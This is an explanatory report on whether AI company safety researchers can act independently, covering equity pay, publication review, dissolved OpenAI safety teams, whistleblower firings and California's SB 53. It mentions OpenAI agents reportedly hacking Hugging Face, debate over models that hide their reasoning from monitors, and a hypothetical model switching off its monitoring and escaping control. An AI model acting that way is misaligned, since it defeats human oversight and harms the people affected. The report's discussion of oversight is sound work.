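Whom a safety team reports to matters as well as the formal process. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Chen argued that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

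Both views could be right. A researcher who sees a model early can suggest an easy fix instead of having only the option of asking for a delay a week before launch. But if the fix doesn't work, one person is now responsible for both the safety finding and the research schedule, and has to weigh them against each other.

Anthropic gives some power to people outside its management through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, the Trust has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and to approve the choice of reviewers. If the company wants to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.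 These powers are a check on executives, but they don't let a safety researcher stop a release.

### Pay, shares and non-compete clauses

The best-known pay figures are for star researchers. Some top AI researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop people leaving for a start-up founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

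Many people, including some outside the leadership, made about $10 million when OpenAI bought back employees' shares, according to two former employees cited in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026). Neither article separates safety researchers from other staff, so these figures show what is possible at OpenAI but not what a typical safety researcher has.

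Employees usually have to stay for a certain time before their equity vests, or becomes fully theirs. Someone who has just joined can therefore have a conflict of interest before owning any shares, because they would forfeit the equity if they quit or lost the job.

Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete clauses, which stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months after they leave. They do no work during that time but keep their normal salary. Google defends the clauses as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). A researcher who quits over safety would still be paid but could lose touch with the newest models. The clauses may matter less to someone moving to a university or nonprofit, since the reports mainly concern moves to competitors.

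**An illustration of what a safety finding could cost.** Suppose a safety researcher has $10 million in equity, and a finding of theirs cuts the share price by 10%. The loss depends on the kind of equity. A share option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value here is the market price minus that fixed price. (Real options are worth somewhat more than this before they expire.)

| What the researcher has | Value before | Value after | Loss |
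|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in cash | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Shares worth $10 million | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Options to buy $20 million of shares for $10 million | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |

A researcher with $500,000 in shares would lose $50,000 if the price fell 10%. The researcher also can't be sure that the price will fall. If they put the chance of a 10% fall at one in 20, the expected loss on $10 million in shares is $50,000.

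Most safety findings probably do not affect the company's share price, and a finding that lets the company fix a fault before launch may protect the price. The conflict of interest is greatest for the rare findings that would delay or cancel an important model, which are also the ones the public most needs to know about.

### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl proposes that AI companies pay cash instead of equity to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. The companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including these evaluators. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn about risks could lose a great deal of money by doing so.

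One commenter favoured paying evaluators in cash but raised the objection that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money. If evaluators own shares like everyone else, their colleagues may also see them as loyal to the company and take a costly recommendation more seriously. Another reply was that a company should act on the estimated risk, and that if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its process is already broken.

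Another objection was the cost of replacing equity with cash. A commenter guessed that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for a thousand people would cost roughly $600 million a year. But only a small part of the staff evaluates risks. Based on the same guess, replacing equity for the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic would cost about $67 million a year, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford.

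It is hard to decide who should be paid in cash instead of equity. OpenAI's executives can reject the safety advisory group's recommendation, so a rule that covered only the evaluators would leave the conflict of interest with the people who make the final decision. Executives also tend to own far more equity. Extending the rule to them would mean changing how nearly every technology company pays its leaders.

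A rule that safety staff be paid in cash instead of equity could also make safety jobs less attractive. Even if the two are worth the same at hiring, employees with equity gain much more if the company succeeds. Some good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more powerful instead.

### The exchange over Carlsmith's equity

In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was moving to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, where he had worked full time since 2019, mostly on how transformative and dangerous AI might be. In the post, he wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also wrote that he wanted to stay financially comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost value, but that some risk of "distorting incentives" would remain.

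Scholl asked in the comments why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity at all. Someone who evaluates Claude's character might conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe, and Scholl thought such a person should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

Another Anthropic employee with equity defended the practice. The employee had argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money and could hardly remember thinking about their shares while doing so. They admitted that many things biased them, including their friends, their colleagues and a secure, prestigious job, but thought the shares contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the bias. They had also made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. Many colleagues planned to give to similar causes, so even without shares, the employee would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic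 to succeed.

The best argument for paying evaluators in shares is that switching to cash would leave the larger biases in place. An evaluator who holds no shares still has lunch with the people whose model they might delay. The employee's statement that they don't think about money is weaker evidence, as another commenter pointed out, because people don't notice everything that influences them.

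The best argument on the other side came from a comment about how uncertain AI risk is. Researchers will rarely face an obvious choice between their savings and human survival. Much more often, they will have to decide whether an unclear test result justifies a delay, and honest people easily talk themselves into the convenient answer in such cases.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could affect his behaviour as well as his beliefs. He added that a salary could have similar effects, since an employee may not want to risk it by annoying people. But the equity was worth too much to turn down casually. He might donate some of it, and it would also give him security, help his family and let him fund his own projects. He decided to accept it for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

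Commenters also disagreed about who sounds more credible. Inside Anthropic, a shareholder who calls for a delay can say that everyone will lose money, themselves included. Many people outside the company assume that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they may find a researcher without shares easier to believe.

Nobody in the exchange had measured how equity affects safety judgments. Even if the employee was right that equity is the smaller problem, paying risk assessors in cash instead of equity seems worthwhile, because a company can remove equity by changing a contract but can't do much about friendships.

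### Review before publication

A company has legitimate reasons to read its researchers' papers before publication, since a paper may reveal a trade secret or explain how to misuse a model. But the same review lets the company hold back a paper because it would be embarrassing.

Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined. He needs Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his work there, but can write freely about anything else, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated on his plans for writing about AI. He was already a well-known author, so a new graduate might not get the same terms.

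In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its vetting of research stricter, with a six-month embargo on some papers and several approvals required before publication (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). According to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the embargo covers strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

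That answer confirms that the policies were changing, but not that the laboratory suppressed unwelcome results. The evidence for suppression is what current and former scientists told the newspaper. The new rules were reportedly meant to keep competitors from benefiting from Google's research. They could still affect safety papers, because they reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposes weaknesses in products, and safety researchers often look for such weaknesses.

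Strict publication rules can also drive people away. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI staff, found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have contributed, but rivals were also offering more cash and shares that were not yet publicly traded.

The dispute at OpenAI raised the same problem, though it concerned economics rather than dangerous capabilities. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the economic research team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED learned of the message from sources familiar with it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Cunningham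 now works on AI capabilities and evaluation methods at the nonprofit METR.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world and people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesman denied that OpenAI suppresses research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. The company has since published a list of outside economists who join the team part time to lead their own projects.

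Kwon's message can mean that OpenAI should help solve the problems its researchers find, which is reasonable. It can also mean that results must fit the company's plans before OpenAI publishes them. The expansion doesn't show which he meant, because OpenAI could publish more papers and still hold back unfavourable ones. The outside economists would be better evidence if some of them published findings that OpenAI would have preferred not to see.

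Before Cunningham, Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had once criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was not an employee who needed permission to publish, but employees could infer from the episode that such criticism was unwelcome.

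### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

A safety team can also lose its leader or budget, or be shut down entirely. OpenAI dissolved three teams, each with a different job, between May 2024 and February 2026.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to safely build AI smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Obsolete cites reporting by Fortune that the team never received what it was promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence. By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI remained at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024).

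Brundage's AGI Readiness team examined whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. There is no record of OpenAI publicly promising the team computing power comparable to what it promised Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded the team when Brundage resigned in October 2024. Brundage planned to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, and the other staff moved to other OpenAI teams. Chatterji took over the part of the team that studied economics, the subject over which Cunningham later fell out with the company.

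OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained this mission to employees and the public and was supposed to keep the company's operations consistent with it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he had left OpenAI by August 2026.

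Mission Alignment did very different work from Superalignment, though The Next Web describes it as Superalignment's successor. Mission Alignment was a team of about seven people who explained and monitored the company's mission, which can't replace a technical programme with a claim to a fifth of the company's computers.

A fourth group, Preparedness, which tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, lost its separate structure without a formal announcement. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the group's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 to work on health care, and OpenAI spread the team's tasks across several groups. The company said the Safety Advisory Group now handled all the governance. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real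 power.

A safety team's work can continue after the company dissolves the team. Staff who move to a product team may prevent more harm there than they could by writing papers in a separate department. But once the team is gone, nobody can hold the company to a public promise about the team's budget, and managers with other priorities may give its former members new tasks. To tell whether safety work has shrunk, outsiders would need to know how much staff time and computing power it still receives across the company.

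### Should safety researchers join at all?

Some people who worry about AI think safety researchers should refuse to work at these companies. Remmelt Ellen makes this case in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Alignment methods often make models more useful and easier to sell, so safety work can speed up the development it is meant to make safer. Managers can also reassign researchers and dismiss those who refuse. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and reassure customers, whatever the team achieves.

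A member of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at AI companies, disagreed. The organisation thinks such a job, sometimes even one outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers, though it also advises taking enormous care before joining a company that might do great harm. Ellen objected that many people who use its job board never read that advice.

One commenter defended joining by arguing that if a worried researcher turns the job down, the company will hire someone less skilled or less concerned and look just as responsible to the public. On this view, fewer of the company's staff will also argue for caution over time.

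Ellen answered that this treats the choice as purely individual. If a whole community of researchers stopped endorsing these jobs, the companies would lose both talent and respectability, and the public would notice. But a boycott needs many participants, and one researcher who stays away while everyone else takes the jobs achieves very little.

The replacement argument is also less convincing for senior people. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed have too few experienced researchers, so a company probably can't replace one easily. A senior researcher could do unusually valuable safety work inside the company, but would also lend it more credibility and could speed up its product development more.

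Carlsmith took these objections seriously and joined Anthropic anyway. He thinks the good from its safety research and its example to others probably outweighs the harm from its contribution to the race between companies, though he is not sure. He accepts that concentrating so many safety researchers at one company may make them think alike and discourage them from criticising it. He tried to limit the credibility he lent Anthropic by writing publicly that neither it nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people.

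The case for joining is strongest when the work requires an unreleased model and the researcher has a real chance of changing it. It is weaker for someone whose main contribution is public criticism, because an outsider can do that without anyone's approval. Superalignment did not get the computing power it was publicly promised, which suggests getting specific commitments on computing power, publication and authority before accepting a job, although even these may not be kept. A researcher can at least decide in advance when to leave. Carlsmith wrote that he would have a strong reason to go if the job kept him from writing in public as much as he wanted.

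## What happens to company researchers who speak out?

Carlsmith secured the right to write freely about AI risk before he joined Anthropic. If researchers without a similar right criticise their employer or tell an outsider about a danger, they have to rely on the company's tolerance and on employment law that mostly predates the technology.

### Early cases at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. Google had told her to either withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied that she would work towards a leaving date unless Google met certain conditions, and it said it was accepting her resignation immediately. She says Google fired her.

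Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* places her case in a wider pattern. A company sets up a team to study the harms of its products, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cuts the team's funding. Some members then speak out, and the company disbands the team in a reorganisation. On this account, people go public after they have already lost the argument inside the company, so it is hard to tell how much they lost by speaking out.

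In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. At first it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recounts. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for raising concerns with the board about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his departure.

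Staff who left OpenAI voluntarily could also lose money for speaking out. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it, with no end date. They could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked losing vested equity. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so former staff who kept their equity still needed the company to let them take part in the sales it organised.

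Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Transformer reported in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI and wanted to be able to criticise it.

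OpenAI dropped the arrangement within days of it becoming public in May 2024. Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and said that OpenAI was changing it, according to Vox (2024). He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless that promise was mutual.

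This is the clearest case of a company restricting its former researchers' speech, because the terms were in writing and we don't have to guess at a manager's motives. The terms could work without OpenAI enforcing them, since someone with $2 million at stake had a strong reason to keep quiet. Nobody outside the company knows how many people kept quiet because of them.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was of little use to them because it covers reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

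"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or retaliate against critics by withholding money they had earned. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets. They would also not punish employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

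The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous, but William Saunders, who had resigned from the Superalignment team, signed by name. In testimony to the Senate that September, Saunders (2024) asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman about the gap between OpenAI's public statements and reports of how it treated staff. They wanted details of the company's whistleblower protections to judge whether Congress needed to intervene.

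### How three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Wang, a program manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing". Pacing the Frontier adopted the term in July 2026, when it was published as a statement by AI company staff in favour of slowing development.

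The fullest account of the events is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times. That summer, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal that companies rule out such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

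Balesni says he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent it to Greenblatt after removing company secrets. He says OpenAI had already authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July and had agreed to let METR examine the incident. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's technical point of contact. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

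On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

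Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three say that they were not its source and don't know who was.

### Two accounts of the reasons

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. It did not say what he had done or when, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

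Balesni was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies doing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that he called the firings "pretextual" and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing.

OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

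OpenAI has said consistently that it fired the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company publicly called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the unapproved use of Signal was one reason for the firings but not the only one, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

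Both accounts could be partly true. A company that suspects someone of leaking a model's design has good reason to investigate, and disappearing messages to the suspected leaker would worry most investigators. Korbak may also be right that such messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But OpenAI has not publicly identified any information that the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether they revealed a valuable secret or broke a minor rule.

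The three researchers' claim about OpenAI's motive rests mainly on timing and on how outspoken they had been. By their own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, and there is no sign that the company dismissed signatories in general, so agreeing with Wang about pacing was not enough to get someone fired. Unlike most of the others, Korbak and Balesni combined their criticism with close contact with outside researchers.

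The rules on that contact may have been unclear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. This makes an honest mistake more likely, and it seems to conflict with the company's statement that the policies were clear. The written rules from August would help settle the question, as would a comparison with the other employees whom the security team questioned. If OpenAI kept people who had also used Signal with outsiders but had said less about safety, the three would have a much stronger case.

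### The three requests and what followed

On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not to use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. They also asked it to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and called for open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules on how staff may work with them. The three did not ask for their jobs back.

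A research leader at OpenAI had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The blogger thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would express support whether or not it meant it, and suggested that an early test would be whether it set clear and reasonable rules on outside contact. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such rules.

The first request had a mixed result. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November, but all three researchers think the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The agreements do make it harder to argue that OpenAI used the firings to end its work with METR.

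Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, but no reply appears to have become public.

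The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. There is no suggestion that OpenAI punished the two employees, but their warning apparently had no effect.

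More documents may emerge from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit, filed in November, alleges that the company knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. It cites the Hugging Face attack, so internal warnings about monitoring could become evidence even if the court never considers the dismissals.

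OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is just as hard to judge. In the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, concede that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

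### Three people who resigned

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with plans to study poetry. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific misconduct.

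Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same month, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She objected to the business model rather than to catastrophic risk. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that users had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs to the chatbot, and argued that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

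Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him days earlier.

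Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. But according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had concluded that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. A better internal channel for complaints would not have addressed that objection.

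Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so at least one senior researcher there could publicly agree with a damaging criticism and keep the job. A junior employee might not feel as safe, since Hubinger would be much harder to replace.

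Resignations can also affect companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections from staff influence AI companies because many people there want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear losing talent. OpenAI's retreat over the exit agreements fits this explanation, although bad publicity alone would have been a sufficient reason.

### What California's law protects

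California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written with these researchers in mind. Its whistleblower rules cover employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably have qualified, but Coxon, a pretraining researcher, probably would not. Hitzig would have been even less likely to qualify because her work was on economics.

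A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. The second ground does not require such a danger.

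The law bars the company from punishing an employee for such a report or using a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who reported a concern on its status. But the law protects only reports made to certain recipients.

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a new model has been switching off its monitoring during internal tests. The researcher reasonably believes the model could escape the company's control and cause a catastrophe.

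| Whom the researcher tells | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the researcher | Yes |
| Another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

This result holds even though METR may understand the danger better than anyone in the attorney general's office. It also holds if METR's staff have desks inside the company, because they are still not its employees. The company can permit its own staff to talk to them, as Anthropic has done for most subjects other than model designs, but the protection then comes from company policy. The company can change that policy or dispute whether a particular message followed it.

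If the researcher tells both a manager and METR, the company could say that it fired the researcher only for the conversation with METR. If the researcher shows that the protected report to the manager contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway. A written ban on sharing information through unapproved channels would help the company prove this.

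The three former OpenAI researchers would be in roughly this position if they sued. SB 53 would give them little protection for their contact with METR and Greenblatt. Their internal warnings about monitorability might be protected if they could show that they reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic and that the warnings played a part in the decision. But a general argument that companies should preserve monitorability may be too broad to count as a report of a specific danger. The law would also have given Aschenbrenner little protection for sharing his document with outside researchers.

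### Federal and European protection

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

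The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill and that Grassley named restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for it. But the bill would not protect a researcher who takes concerns only to METR, because an independent nonprofit is neither the researcher's employer nor a government body.

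The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which may be the more promising route because Congress has to pass that bill.

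Another federal package could weaken state protection before a replacement exists. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that, for three years, would override state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, but it has since been split into several bills, which Obernolte hoped to recombine for a vote in December. The effect on whistleblowers would depend largely on whether the final text kept those protections.

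The European Union's whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, either inside their organisation or to a public authority. Since August 2026, this has included breaches of the AI Act. The European AI Office also runs a secure online channel where people can report anonymously. Workers who go public can keep their protection in some cases, for instance if they reported the problem first and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they had reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public.

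The directive would help a Google DeepMind researcher in Paris more than one in London or San Francisco. Someone in California can send a report to the AI Office, but cannot count on European employment law to protect their job. The report must also concern a breach of the law. A private message to METR is neither an official report nor a public disclosure, so the gap in protection for disclosures to outside evaluators exists in Europe too.

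### Judging silence from the visible cases

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to speak out. Newspapers report firings and resignations, but they don't cover researchers who keep a concern to themselves, or most of those who raise one and suffer no consequences.

Suppose 100 researchers at each of two companies have a serious safety concern. At the first company, 80 raise it, and at the second, only four do. Managers at each company fire two of those who spoke up. Reporters would find two firings at each company, although the risk of being fired for speaking up is 2.5% at the first and 50% at the second. They would find no cases either at a company that never punished anyone or at one where everyone was too frightened to speak.

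The direct evidence of fear at OpenAI is second-hand. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in the claim, but they also know the people involved. Current employees at first said almost nothing publicly about the dismissals, which could be due to fear, legal advice or ignorance of the facts.

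Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If he is right, company researchers may be withholding their most alarming views even when nobody has threatened them.

While still working at OpenAI, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what it does and glad that he was allowed to say so. Open criticism was evidently possible there before October 2026. Researchers could compare how often OpenAI's safety staff criticised the company in public before and after the firings, using Anthropic's staff as a comparison group. The anonymous channels that SB 53 requires could supply better data if companies published how many reports they receive. A drop in reports could mean fewer problems or more fear of reporting them, so an anonymous survey would also have to ask staff whether they have a serious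 concern they haven't told anyone about.

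## Do company ties change which risks are studied?

A company can influence research through the topics it hires people to study, even if it never punishes anyone for speaking out. Outsiders can't see which projects managers turn down, so researchers have counted published papers instead. Companies and universities study somewhat different risks, but the reasons are much harder to establish.

### What companies and universities publish

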